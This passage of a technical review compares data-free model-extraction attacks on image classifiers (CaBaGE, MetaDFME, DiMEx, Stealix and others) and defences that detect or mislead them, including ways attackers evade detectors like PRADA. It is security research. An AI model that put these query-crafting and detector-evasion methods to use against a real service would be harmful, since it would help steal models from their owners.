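A generator can settle into producing a few kinds of picture, and a clone that trains on them forgets the rest. *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) modifies DisGUIDE to prevent this. It uses eight generators, each supplying an eighth of every batch, so that if one produces too many pictures of one class, the others can compensate. In each round the generators make 1,000 pictures, and the attacker sends only 250 as queries. It picks equal numbers from each class predicted by the clones, and within a class it prefers the pictures on which the clones disagree most. The replay store has a separate section for each class, and when a section is full, the attacker tends to discard the pictures that are easiest for the clones.

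Because the generators are trained without the victim, extra generator steps use no queries. With hard labels on CIFAR-100, taking eight generator steps per round instead of one raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. In DFME, the same change would have used most of the query budget.

Unlike earlier attacks, CaBaGE also does not assume that the attacker knows how many classes the victim has. It adds an output to the clones whenever the victim returns a new label. Even without knowing the number of classes, CaBaGE reached 89.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8 million hard labels. With soft labels on CIFAR-100, it reached 76.0%, against the victim's 77.5%, and agreed with the victim on 89.6% of test pictures.

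Part of CaBaGE's advantage over DisGUIDE comes from replaying earlier queries more. With 25,000 queries against one handwritten-digit classifier, DisGUIDE reached 18% with its usual three replay batches and 74% with twelve, the number CaBaGE uses. CaBaGE reached 86%. When Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues gave both attacks twelve batches, CaBaGE did significantly better in 10 of 13 tests and worse in one.

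Attacks that start from random weights still do poorly on small query budgets. With 250,000 queries, CaBaGE's clones reached only 33% and 26% on two CIFAR-10 victims, and DisGUIDE's reached 25% and 18%. The IDEAL attack had appeared to do far better with as few queries, but Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues found that its code sent the victim up to 162 flipped and shifted versions of each picture on the CIFAR sets and counted them as one query. When they limited it to the budget stated in its paper, it scored 26% and 20% on the same two victims.

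### When to stop

Every update to the generator changes the pictures the clones train on, so their accuracy on real pictures goes up and down during an attack. The attacker can't see this without a test set. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac reran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 and measured a clone's accuracy at 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million.

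Their own attack, MetaDFME, keeps the generator from wandering. It uses meta-learning, which means training a network to be a good starting point for quick adaptation. In each round the attacker copies the generator, gives the copy two training steps against the current clones, and uses the copy to make the queries. The original then moves only part of the way towards the copy:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̂ − θ)

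θ stands for the original's weights, θ̂ for the copy's, and ε for a small rate. If a weight starts at 1.00, the copy's steps take it to 1.20 and ε is 0.1, then the original moves to 1.02. The next round starts from 1.02, so the pictures keep whatever was common to many rounds and change less from one to the next.

In Nguyen and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, MetaDFME reached a final accuracy of 85.2% and DisGUIDE 81.8%, both with 10 million hard labels. The lead was largest early, with average accuracy of 76.4% against 61.2% in the second quarter of the budget and 83.0% against 80.9% in the last. MetaDFME's result also depends on using two adaptation steps, as the clone reached 81.0% with one step and 83.2% with five.

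These swings in the clone's accuracy may matter less than the 7.4-million example suggests. Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues lower the learning rate at 40% and 80% of the budget, and in their hard-label CIFAR-10 runs the final clone was on average one point less accurate than the best one along the way. An attacker who fixes the budget in advance and follows such a schedule stops after the learning rate has been lowered, rather than at a random moment.

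### The attacks side by side

The figures below come from each attack's own researchers and cover only the data-free versions. "M" means million queries, and accuracies list the victim first, then the clone.

| Attack | Year | Labels | CIFAR-10 queries | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 queries | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 2021 | soft | 20M | 95.5% → 88.1% | – | – |
| DFMS | 2022 | soft | 20M | 95.6% → 91.2% | – | – |
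| DisGUIDE | 2023 | soft | 20M | 95.5% → 94.0% | 10M | 77.5% → 69.5% |
| CaBaGE | 2024 | soft | 20M | 95.5% → 94.4% | 10M | 77.5% → 76.0% |
| DFMS-HL | 2022 | hard | 8M | 95.6% → 84.5% | 10M | 78.5% → 43.6% |
| DisGUIDE, 18-layer CIFAR-100 victim | 2023 | hard | 8M | 95.5% → 87.9% | 10M | 77.7% → 62.0% |
| DisGUIDE, 34-layer CIFAR-100 victim | 2023 | hard | as above | as above | 10M | 77.5% → 58.7% |
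| CaBaGE | 2024 | hard | 8M | 95.5% → 89.3% | 10M | 77.5% → 64.5% |
| MetaDFME | 2025 | hard | 10M | 95.6% → 85.2% | 10M | 77.3% → 56.4% |

The CIFAR-10 columns are fairly comparable, since every victim is a 34-layer network of about the same accuracy and every clone has 18 layers. In the hard-label CIFAR-100 results, DFMS-HL, MetaDFME and the first DisGUIDE row use 18-layer victims and clones, whereas CaBaGE attacks a 34-layer victim. DisGUIDE's two rows suggest that matching the architectures adds about 3 points, so CaBaGE's lead over the results for 18-layer victims is probably larger than it looks.

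MetaDFME's results in the table look worse than those of earlier methods because Nguyen and colleagues tested under harsher conditions. They noticed that DisGUIDE's code scaled the victim's own images to the range of the generator's output, which a real attacker could rarely count on, and they removed the scaling. Under their conditions, DisGUIDE dropped to 50.2% on CIFAR-100, and DFME reached only 59.1% on CIFAR-10 from 30 million soft labels. DFME had also fallen far short of its published accuracy when Zhu and colleagues tested it. None of these comparisons tested MetaDFME against CaBaGE.

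### Were millions of queries ever needed?

Apart from DFMS-HL with its shapes, these attacks start from random weights and learn everything from the victim. A real attacker has no reason to be so austere, because pretrained models are free to download. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested what such an attacker could do with hard labels and at most 45,000 queries, fewer than the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's training set. They had Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, make pictures from prompts such as "truck photo" and "sparrow photo". Their clone was an 18-layer network with weights pretrained on ImageNet. This is its accuracy against a 34-layer victim with 93.6%:

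| Queries | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures, chosen at random | 66.1% | 69.4% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| Synthetic pictures, chosen by active learning | 68.3% | 72.8% | 78.5% | 78.9% | – |
| The victim's own training pictures, chosen at random | 82.3% | 89.1% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

In active learning, the attacker uses the partly trained clone to choose which pictures to query. The attacker first trains the clone on a small random set, then finds the remaining pictures whose label the clone would change after a very slight alteration. The attacker sends a varied subset of these to the victim and retrains the clone. This is similar to how CaBaGE chooses 250 pictures from 1,000.

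The 10,000 queries used to reach 78.5% would cost $10 to $20. Oliynyk and colleagues also list earlier data-free attacks, including Beetham and colleagues' hard-label attack, which took 20 million queries to reach 78.7%. So an attacker who accepts a clone that scores just under 80% doesn't need millions of queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) also uses images from a diffusion model, with a budget of 5,000 hard labels on CIFAR-10.

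Clones trained on synthetic pictures do not come near CaBaGE's 89.3% accuracy at any query budget in the table. Their accuracy barely rises after 10,000 queries, while clones trained on the real training pictures keep improving, so the limit seems to be the pictures themselves rather than their number.

The comparison is also uneven because the clone that reached 73.7% was pretrained. Oliynyk and colleagues also trained a smaller network, SimpleNet, from random weights on the same synthetic pictures, and it reached 43.0% with 10,000 queries. The missing pretraining doesn't explain the whole drop, since SimpleNet also trails by about 12 points on real pictures. But 43.0% is still more than CaBaGE's clones reached with 250,000 queries, which suggests that recognisable pictures help a great deal even without a pretrained clone. The attacker does need to know the names of the classes, and CIFAR-10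 is a favourable case because any image generator can draw its classes, such as trucks. A classifier of faults in turbine blades, for example, would be a harder test.

Oliynyk and colleagues also think that researchers have focused too much on matching the clone's architecture to the victim's and too little on the victim's accuracy. With 1,000 real pictures, an 18-layer clone of the 34-layer victim did better than a 34-layer one (82.3% against 79.4%), because that is too little data to benefit from the larger network. Their best clone of that victim gave the same answer as the victim on 98.4% of the pictures the victim got right, but on only 21.1% of those it got wrong. A more accurate victim makes fewer of these hard-to-copy mistakes, so it is easier to copy faithfully. Against a 34-layer victim with 97.1% accuracy, fidelity rose from 93.5% to 96.8%.

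Even with realistic synthetic pictures, an attacker still has trouble judging how good the clone is. Oliynyk and colleagues held back 5,000 synthetic pictures as a test set, as a real attacker might. A clone trained on 10,000 randomly chosen queries scored 95.1% on those pictures but 73.7% on real photographs.

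## Queries drawn from pretrained image generators

Oliynyk and colleagues used truck and sparrow images from Stable Diffusion, which could already generate them without any training against the victim model. An attacker who starts with such a generator skips the wasteful early stage of a data-free attack, when the queries are noise.

### Why an untrained generator starts with noise

A new generator has random weights, so it produces static, and the clone, which is also untrained, gives it little guidance at first. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran DFME and DisGUIDE with 5,000 hard-label queries on CIFAR-10. The generated images still looked like static at the end, and the clones scored 10% to 14%.

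*DiMEx*, a 2026 paper by Thesia and Suthar, calls this the "cold start" problem and attributes it to a victim's decision boundaries being undefined for noise. That is too strong, since a classifier gives some answer to any input, and static was enough to copy the digit reader, though not the photo classifier.

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, following a text prompt if it has one. The victim receives only the finished picture. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, removes noise from a compressed version of the picture called a latent. The latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and a decoder expands it into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels.

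An attacker with a pretrained generator also doesn't need DFME's slope estimates, which are fragile. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reran DFME on CIFAR-10 with 20 million soft-label queries and got a clone with 87.4% accuracy. Rounding the images to the values an ordinary image file can hold cut accuracy to 76.4%, and also switching to hard labels cut it to 23.7%.

### DiMEx: searching for pictures the victim is unsure about

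DiMEx keeps Stable Diffusion's weights fixed and searches its latent space for useful pictures. The search method is Bayesian optimisation, which is designed for functions that are expensive to evaluate. It works like this:

1. The attacker picks a point θ in a space with few dimensions and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix A to get a full latent, z = Aθ. Searching all 16,384 dimensions directly would be hopeless.
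2. The attacker makes a cloud of slightly different latents around z, decodes each into a picture and sends the pictures to the victim.
3. The attacker calculates how unsure the victim was about the picture at z.
4. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untried points and how uncertain each prediction is, takes in the new result. The attacker uses it to choose the next θ.
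5. When the budget runs out, the attacker trains the clone on all the pictures and answers.

The search measures how unsure the victim is by the entropy of its answer, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. For the three bird photographs in the previous section, H is 0.75 for A, 1.10 for B and 0.11 for C. The search would therefore favour pictures like B, the near tie, because they lie close to a boundary between classes. The clone learns which way the boundary runs from the cloud around each one.

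This objective needs probabilities. A hard label has an entropy of zero for every picture, which would leave the search with nothing to follow, yet Thesia and Suthar report results for hard labels too. These are the percentages of test pictures on which the clone agreed with the victim, with DiMEx first and DFME second:

| Victim's task | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
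| House-number digits (SVHN) | 52.1 / 35.6 | 81.5 / 75.2 | 92.4 / 94.1 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 41.5 / 25.1 | 68.9 / 62.3 | 83.1 / 85.2 |
| Larger photographs (STL-10) | 45.2 / 12.4 | 71.4 / 35.6 | 80.8 / 79.4 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.0 / 5.0 | 45.0 / 18.0 | 59.4 / 40.0 |

DiMEx leads early on, but by 100,000 queries DFME has caught up on every task except CIFAR-100. The DFME figures are hard to believe, though, because Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million soft labels to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a hundred times as many queries, with far more information in each answer. At their settings, 2,000 queries are enough for only one round of the attack. Since the baseline looks wrong, the size of DiMEx's lead is uncertain.

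The attacker needs no class names or example pictures. Thesia and Suthar say that DiMEx's queries lie among natural images and so defeat detectors that look for unfamiliar inputs, but they did not measure how close the queries are to the victim's data. Their evidence is a printed sample of digit-like pictures and the poor performance of one older detector, PRADA. The search may even lead away from the victim's data, because DiMEx looks for pictures the classifier is unsure about, and a classifier is usually confident about pictures like those it trained on.

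### A detector for the search itself

Thesia and Suthar also propose a defence, the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble, which makes two checks. In the first, the owner trains several small models on different parts of the training data and counts how many choose the same class as the main model. Too little agreement makes a query suspicious, because an attacker tunes queries against the main model alone.

The second check uses the order of a customer's queries. The owner records the main model's internal features for each query, calculates the change in features from one query to the next, and averages the cosine between successive changes. If four queries have features (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1), the cosines are 1 and 0.71. Their average of 0.85 suggests that the customer is moving the queries in a consistent direction.

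On CIFAR-10, DiMEx's success rate was 84.9% with no defence, 55.4% with the first check, 41.2% with the second and 21.6% with both. With PRADA, which examines the distances between a customer's queries, the success rate was 61.2%. The full defence reduced accuracy for legitimate users by 1.4% and added about 2 milliseconds per query. Thesia and Suthar do not define "success rate", and 84.9% matches none of the agreement figures they give for DiMEx on CIFAR-10.

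The second check also has a theoretical problem. The average cosine for independent queries, which Thesia and Suthar assume ordinary customers send, is about −0.5, not near zero as they expect. This is because a step out to an unusual point tends to be followed by a step back towards the middle. The lower baseline should make a steady drift easier to spot. But the pictures within one DiMEx cloud are also independent draws around a common centre, so most of the attacker's steps should look like a customer's. Only the moves between clouds could show a direction, and an attacker could hide those by mixing in unrelated pictures. Thesia and Suthar did not test this.

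### Prompts made from class names

Shi and colleagues skipped the search and wrote a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a church". For each dataset, they generated 200,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion and shrank them to the victim's input size. Before querying the victim, they trained the clone on these pictures, using the class named in each prompt as the label.

At that point the clone had 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any queries. It reached 81.5% with 5,000 hard labels from the victim and 87.9% with 200,000, against the victim's 93.9%. Soft labels helped much more, and 5,000 of them gave 88.8%. On CIFAR-100 the clone started at 45.5% and reached 60.5% with 150,000 hard labels or 72.3% with soft ones.

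Most of this clone's accuracy therefore came from its initial training rather than from copying the victim. Blocking all 5,000 hard-label queries would have lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. The initial training also makes the comparison with earlier attacks uneven. Shi and colleagues report 12.6% for DisGUIDE, also with 5,000 queries, but DisGUIDE did not start with 200,000 labelled pictures. Without the initial training, Shi and colleagues' clone scored 47.9%.

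The attacker has to know the class names. Shi and colleagues assume that the generated pictures approximate the real data but do not measure how close they are.

### Real photographs chosen by name

An attacker who knows the class names may not need a generator. E³, an attack by Zhu and colleagues, queries the victim with real photographs from ImageNet, although they present it as data-free. It uses a language model to score each of ImageNet's 1,000 category names by its similarity to the victim's class names, then draws more photographs from the higher-scoring categories.

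With 100,000 soft-label queries, the clone reached 94.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 95.0%, and 72.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.3%. On CIFAR-10, choosing categories by name beat picking ImageNet photographs at random by only 0.37 points, so an attacker who knew nothing about the classes would have done almost as well. Much of the clone's accuracy comes from the training method, which includes a very high distillation temperature of 1,000.

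Zhu and colleagues plot the chosen photographs beside CIFAR-10's in a classifier's feature space and observe that the top-ranked categories cover it well. They give no figure for the distance between the two sets.

### Stealix: using the victim to correct the prompt

Prompts based on class names work well for trucks and churches but badly for specialised images. The EuroSAT dataset, for example, contains satellite photographs sorted into ten kinds of land use, including "Residential". Zhuang and colleagues had a vision-language model write a prompt for that class, and it produced "an aerial view of a residential area". The victim model classified only 8.8% of the resulting images as residential.

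Their attack, Stealix, assumes that the attacker has one real picture per class and no class names. The victim returns only hard labels. For each class, the attacker repeats three steps:

1. **Write a prompt.** The attacker starts from a random prompt and adjusts it using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture. The adjustment brings the prompt closer to the real picture and to a generated picture that the victim put in the right class, and further from a generated picture that the victim put in a wrong one.
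2. **Score it.** Stable Diffusion makes ten pictures from the prompt, and the attacker sends them to the victim. The share that comes back with the right class is the "prompt consistency".
3. **Breed new ones.** A genetic algorithm keeps the best-scoring set of three pictures and recombines the others to make the next prompts.

In one run, the real picture for the class "person" also contained a large dog. The first prompt produced dogs, and none of the ten pictures was classified as "person". The attacker used one of them as a negative example, and all ten pictures from the next prompt were classified correctly. The prompts are mostly gibberish, and the one for "Residential" scored 71.0%.

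With 500 hard-label queries per class, the clones reached these accuracies:

| Source of the queries | Satellite images (EuroSAT) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Everyday scenes (PASCAL VOC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own training pictures | 95.6% | 76.7% | 34.6% |
| Stealix | 65.9% | 49.6% | 40.0% |
| Stable Diffusion with class names | 51.2% | 27.4% | 24.0% |
| Unrelated pictures (Knockoff Nets) | 40.1% | 24.4% | 22.3% |
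| DFME, with 2 million queries per class | 11.1% | 23.7% | 6.6% |
| Victim's own accuracy | 98.2% | 93.8% | 82.7% |

Stealix beats the victim's own training pictures on PASCAL VOC because that dataset has only about 73 per class. Its lead on CIFAR-10 is less certain. Shi and colleagues got 47.9% without initial training from the same number of pictures generated from class names, so the 27.4% in this table may be low in large part because of Zhuang and colleagues' fixed training settings.

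Of the four attacks, Stealix is the only one whose designers measured how close its pictures come to the victim's data. For each prompt, Zhuang and colleagues used the victim model's internal features to compare the average generated picture with the average of the victim's data. Prompts with higher consistency gave closer pictures. The rank correlation between consistency and distance, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering, ran from −0.63 on EuroSAT to −0.88 on DomainNet, a set of drawings, paintings and photographs. The attacker cannot see the victim's data, but can tell from ten hard labels whether the queries are getting closer to it.

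### Whether "data-free" still fits

Stable Diffusion learned from an enormous number of pictures collected from the web, so it is odd to call an attack that depends on it data-free. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found two meanings in use when they compared 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Some researchers mean that the attack uses no real data at any stage, and others that the clone never trains on real data. Wang and Luan use a third, under which the attacker has no in-distribution data. The choice changes which attacks qualify:

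| Attack | No real data at any stage | Clone never trains on real data | Attacker has no data from the victim's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | yes | yes | yes |
| DiMEx | no | yes | yes |
| Shi and colleagues' prompts | no | yes | yes |
| E³ | no | no | disputable |
| Stealix | no | no | no |

E³ is a disputable case because ImageNet contains dogs and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. Stealix fails all three tests because the attacker has one real picture per class and trains the clone on those pictures.

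Oliynyk and colleagues adopt the second meaning for their own comparison, but concede that it hides the attacker's reliance on existing data. Training a generator on unrelated photographs requires the same data as sending those photographs to the victim, and an attacker who downloads a generator uses such data implicitly. They want researchers to report pretrained models as part of what the attacker has, since a good one may exist for photographs but not for other kinds of data. That seems right, and it would also make query counts easier to compare.

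The third meaning might not hold either. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion can reproduce pictures from its training set, and that models that take text prompts do this much more often than models that don't. If the victim's owner also collected training photographs from the web, the generator could in principle give an attacker a near copy of one. None of the four attacks' designers checked for this.

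### Synthesised but familiar

A synthesised image is out-of-distribution only if it differs from a reference set. DFME's images were out-of-distribution because nothing pushed its generator towards photographs. A pretrained generator has already learned what photographs look like, so when the victim's field is everyday photographs, many of the generated images will fall within the distribution of the victim's own data.

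How much of the victim's data the generated pictures cover depends on the field. Zhuang and colleagues estimated recall, the share of the victim's pictures that lie inside the region covered by the generated ones. For Stealix it was 0.76 on CIFAR-10, 0.66 on DomainNet, 0.49 on EuroSAT and 0.30 on PASCAL VOC. For Stable Diffusion prompted with plain class names, it was between 0.07 and 0.41. On retinal scans, the generator struggled to make anything that looked like a retina. On tissue slides with two classes, the Stealix clone reached 62.2% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the victim and 50% for guessing. Even on CIFAR-10 the match is imperfect, since Oliynyk and colleagues' clone did much worse on real pictures than on synthetic ones.

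A picture can fit the victim's field and still show signs that a generator made it. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained to find those signs. It converts each query into a map of how strongly each pixel affects a pretrained network, which removes most of the picture's content, and looks for traces that generators leave. They report accurate detection on pictures from seven generative adversarial networks and six diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. Such a detector can work even when the attacker's pictures look familiar. However, it depends on ordinary customers sending few generated pictures of their own, and on the traces surviving when an attacker shrinks a picture from 512 pixels across to 32, which merges every 256 pixels into one.

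## Defences that look for unfamiliar queries

To act on the out-of-distribution assumption, an owner needs a score for how unfamiliar each query is, a threshold, and a response to queries that cross it. The owner can refuse to answer, slow the customer down or return a false answer. The main design choice is how to compute the score, because that determines which attackers the defence can catch and which honest customers it will hurt.

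### Confidence as a measure of familiarity

A classifier usually gives a higher top probability to pictures like those it trained on than to other pictures. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) uses this "maximum softmax probability" to measure familiarity. The paper plots it for three sets of queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Unused CIFAR-10 photographs represent customers' queries, and CIFAR-100 photographs represent those of a Knockoff Nets attacker. The third set comes from Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), in which the attacker starts with a few real pictures and repeatedly makes copies, altering each in the direction that raises the clone's error.

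Queries from both attacks clustered at lower values than the customers' queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi conclude that all attacks known at the time "invariably" send out-of-distribution inputs. That claim was already too strong in 2019, because Knockoff Nets had copied the face service using photographs of faces.

Their defence works like this:

1. The owner trains the victim as usual, but also shows it pictures from an unrelated collection and trains it to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for those. This technique, "outlier exposure", widens the gap in confidence.
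2. The owner trains another network, the misinformation model, to be wrong. Its loss is −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to the correct class. A p of 0.9 costs 2.30, while a p of 0.1 costs only 0.11.
3. For each query, the owner computes both networks' answers and mixes them:

answer = (1 − α) × victim's answer + α × misinformation model's answer

α = 1 / (1 + e^(1000(m − τ)))

Here m is the victim's top probability and τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 0.9 and two of the bird photographs from earlier arrive. The probabilities are for sparrow, finch and gull:

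| Query | Victim's answer | m | α | Misinformation model's answer | Answer sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, a clear sparrow | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | about 0 | 0.02, 0.58, 0.40 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| B, nearly a tie | 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.36 | about 1 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 |

The formula allows a gradual blend, but the factor of 1,000 makes the change almost abrupt. α drops from 0.993 to 0.007 as m rises from 0.895 to 0.905.

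An honest customer who sends photograph A gets a false answer, because its top probability of 0.70 is below the threshold. Raising the threshold misleads more attackers and more customers. The paper states this relationship backwards, but its formula is clear. The published version, *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks With Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa, 2020), acknowledges that the method does not suit customers who use the probabilities in later processing.

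Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence against Knockoff Nets, which used 50,000 queries, and JBDA, which expanded 150 real pictures into 9,600. They report that it lowered clone accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for customers by less than 0.5%. In their most striking comparison, on a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the clone's accuracy fell to 14.3%, but at a setting that also lowered the victim's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%.

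The defence relies on the victim being less confident about an attacker's queries than about a customer's, which is not quite the same as the queries being unfamiliar. DiMEx searches for pictures that the victim is unsure about, so it would get false answers. A generator that the attacker trains to raise the victim's confidence would move towards queries that get true answers.

An attacker could also keep only the confident answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that the owner can sharpen the misinformation model's probabilities until both networks look equally confident. They add that the attacker would need many more queries anyway, "in the absence of a way to reliably generate in-distribution inputs".

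### Five models that disagree on strange pictures

The team behind MAZE found a way to mislead an attacker without deciding which queries are suspicious. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, replace the victim with five models. All five learn the normal task, and on pictures from an unrelated collection they learn to give different answers from one another. The training loss for those pictures is

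diversity loss = ln Σ e^cos(yₐ, y_b),

where yₐ and y_b are the lists of probabilities from two of the models, cos is the cosine of the angle between them, and the sum runs over all ten pairs of models. If two models answer 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, 0.90, 0.05, the cosine is 0.11. If they give the same answer it is 1, so training pushes the models apart.

Only one of the five models answers each query. The owner runs the picture through a small network trained on a secret, unrelated task, such as reading house numbers, and its output determines which model answers. The same picture always gets the same model, and a slightly altered copy usually does too, so an attacker can't easily collect all five answers and average them. The choice hardly matters for familiar pictures, because all five models were trained to give the correct class. But two similar unfamiliar pictures can get contradictory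 answers, and a clone trained on such answers learns little.

In this test each attacker sent up to 50,000 natural pictures from another collection, using Knockoff Nets and soft labels. The figures are clone accuracies:

| Victim's task | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Five models | Five models, attacker averages altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 90.2% | 83.5% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
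| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 34.8% | 27.5% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 85.4% | 77.2% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 53.0% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Flowers | 69.9% | 27.2% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

The two defences affected customers about equally in this comparison. The five models' largest loss of accuracy was half a point, on CIFAR-10 (from 94.8% to 94.4%). Training them takes five times as much compute, but answering queries takes only slightly more than before.

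For the last column, the attacker sent five rotated, shifted or recoloured versions of each picture and averaged the answers. This took five times as many queries and recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100, but none on CIFAR-10 or clothing. The remaining two-point gap on CIFAR-100 is not much protection, though Kariyappa and colleagues are right to stress that the attack falls short of an undefended victim.

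The defence made little difference against JBDA. The clothing clone scored 72.3% with the defence and 73.3% without it, because JBDA's pictures are slightly altered copies of real ones, and the five models still agree on them. So the defence relies on attackers' pictures being unusual enough to make the models disagree, and on the owner having chosen outliers that resemble what attackers will send.

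The CIFAR results may make the method look better than it is on that last point, because the owner's outliers came from Tiny Images, a large collection of small web pictures, and the CIFAR-10 attacker used CIFAR-100, which is a selection from that collection. The digit and flower tests are better evidence, since their outliers and attacker's pictures came from unrelated collections. Kariyappa and colleagues did not test the method against MAZE.

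### Rebuilding the picture

*SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does not need to guess at outliers. Its detector uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a whole picture from one with parts hidden. The owner trains it only on the victim's training data, so it should rebuild familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. The error in the rebuilt picture therefore measures how unfamiliar the query is.

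JBDA's pictures would pass this test, because an autoencoder can rebuild a slightly altered photograph about as well as the original. The owner therefore trains a second classifier, the auxiliary model, to give the victim's original answers when it sees the rebuilt pictures. Suppose a JBDA attacker alters a photograph of a frog until the victim answers "deer". Rebuilding the picture tends to wash out the alteration, so the auxiliary model still answers "frog", and the gap between the two answers gives the query away. The full score combines both signals:

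score = a · ‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − a) · ‖V(x) − A(x̂)‖²

Here x is the query, x̂ is the rebuilt picture, V is the victim model, A is the auxiliary model, and a sets the balance between the two terms.

Xie and colleagues compared this score with the confidence of a victim trained with outlier exposure, and with the amount of disagreement among an ensemble of diverse models. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack query gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A coin toss would get 50%. These are the results for a CIFAR-10 victim and 10,000 attack queries:

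| Score | JBDA | Knockoff Nets | DFME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, with outlier exposure | 73.7% | 77.8% | 76.2% |
| Disagreement among models | 74.2% | 71.3% | 81.4% |
| SAME | 80.7% | 83.8% | 98.2% |

Adaptive Misinformation does poorly in the DFME column. It relies on the classifier's confidence, which separates DFME's images from real photographs only about three times in four, even though the images look nothing like photographs. A classifier can assign high confidence to meaningless images. Reconstruction error does much better against DFME, and on handwritten digits SAME reached at least 99% against both Knockoff Nets and DFME.

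An AUROC in the eighties is still too low for refusing queries one at a time. To catch 95% of the attack queries on CIFAR-10, the owner would have to flag 44% of ordinary queries for Knockoff Nets and 58% for JBDA. The problem gets worse when attacks are rare. In a test where 1% of the queries were malicious, catching 95% of them meant flagging 61% of the ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 queries, the owner would refuse 95 malicious ones and about 6,060 ordinary ones.

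This may be why Xie and colleagues also offer a milder response than refusal. In "proof-of-work", the customer's computer must solve a puzzle before it gets the answer, and the puzzle gets harder as the score rises. An honest customer with an unusual picture waits longer but still gets a true answer.

SAME does not change the victim's weights, so it does not reduce accuracy until the owner acts on a score. Xie and colleagues measured an accuracy of 83.3% for the unmodified victim, 80.8% with outlier exposure and 80.4% for the ensemble. Kariyappa and colleagues had found a loss of at most half a point, but their CIFAR-10 classifier was much stronger, so the size of the loss seems to depend on how well the owner trains the models.

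### Distances between one customer's queries

An owner knows more about a query than what is in the picture, because the query arrives from an account that has usually sent others. PRADA, the older detector that DiMEx largely evaded, uses only that history. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, describe the procedure for a single customer:

1. The victim classifies the new query. The owner then measures the distance, pixel by pixel, from this query to the nearest stored query of the same class from the same customer.
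2. The owner adds that distance to a list, and stores the query unless it lies unusually close to one already stored.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, the owner drops extreme values and runs the Shapiro–Wilk test. Its result, W, is near 1 if the distances follow a bell curve and lower if they don't.
4. If W is below a threshold, the owner raises an alarm.

The bell curve arises because distances between random points in a box are close to normally distributed. An attacker who builds queries from earlier queries breaks this pattern. In the JBDA attack that Juuti and colleagues tested, every pixel of a copy moves by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so before any clipping to the valid range, the copy lies exactly √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8 from its original. Hundreds of distances therefore cluster near one value, and W drops.

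PRADA relies on attackers controlling the spacing between their queries in a way that customers do not. It never compares a query with the training data, so it is not an out-of-distribution test. Juuti and colleagues show the difference with simulated honest customers. Some sent only random static and raised no alarm at the chosen thresholds. Others sent real photographs of road signs, 30 in a row as a car approached each sign. These familiar images caused false alarms at the stricter settings, because photographs in a sequence lie close together.

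PRADA can detect an attack quickly when its queries are spaced differently from natural ones. Juuti and colleagues tested it against four attacks, on a digit classifier and a traffic-sign classifier. On digits, it flagged JBDA after 120 queries, only the last 20 or so of which were synthetic. It took 5,560 queries to flag an attack by Tramèr and colleagues, because the first 5,000 were random noise. On traffic signs, one of Juuti and colleagues' own attacks went undetected at the setting that gave no false alarms, because its larger steps happened to match the natural spacing of the photographs. PRADA doesn't change the model's answers before an alarm, and it stores 1 to 30 megabytes of queries per customer. After an alarm, the owner can block the customer or return the second or third most likely class.

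An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries until the distances between queries look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least three to ten dummies for each useful query, and all the simple ways they tried of making dummies failed. Spreading the queries over many accounts is easier, and they admit it would defeat PRADA.

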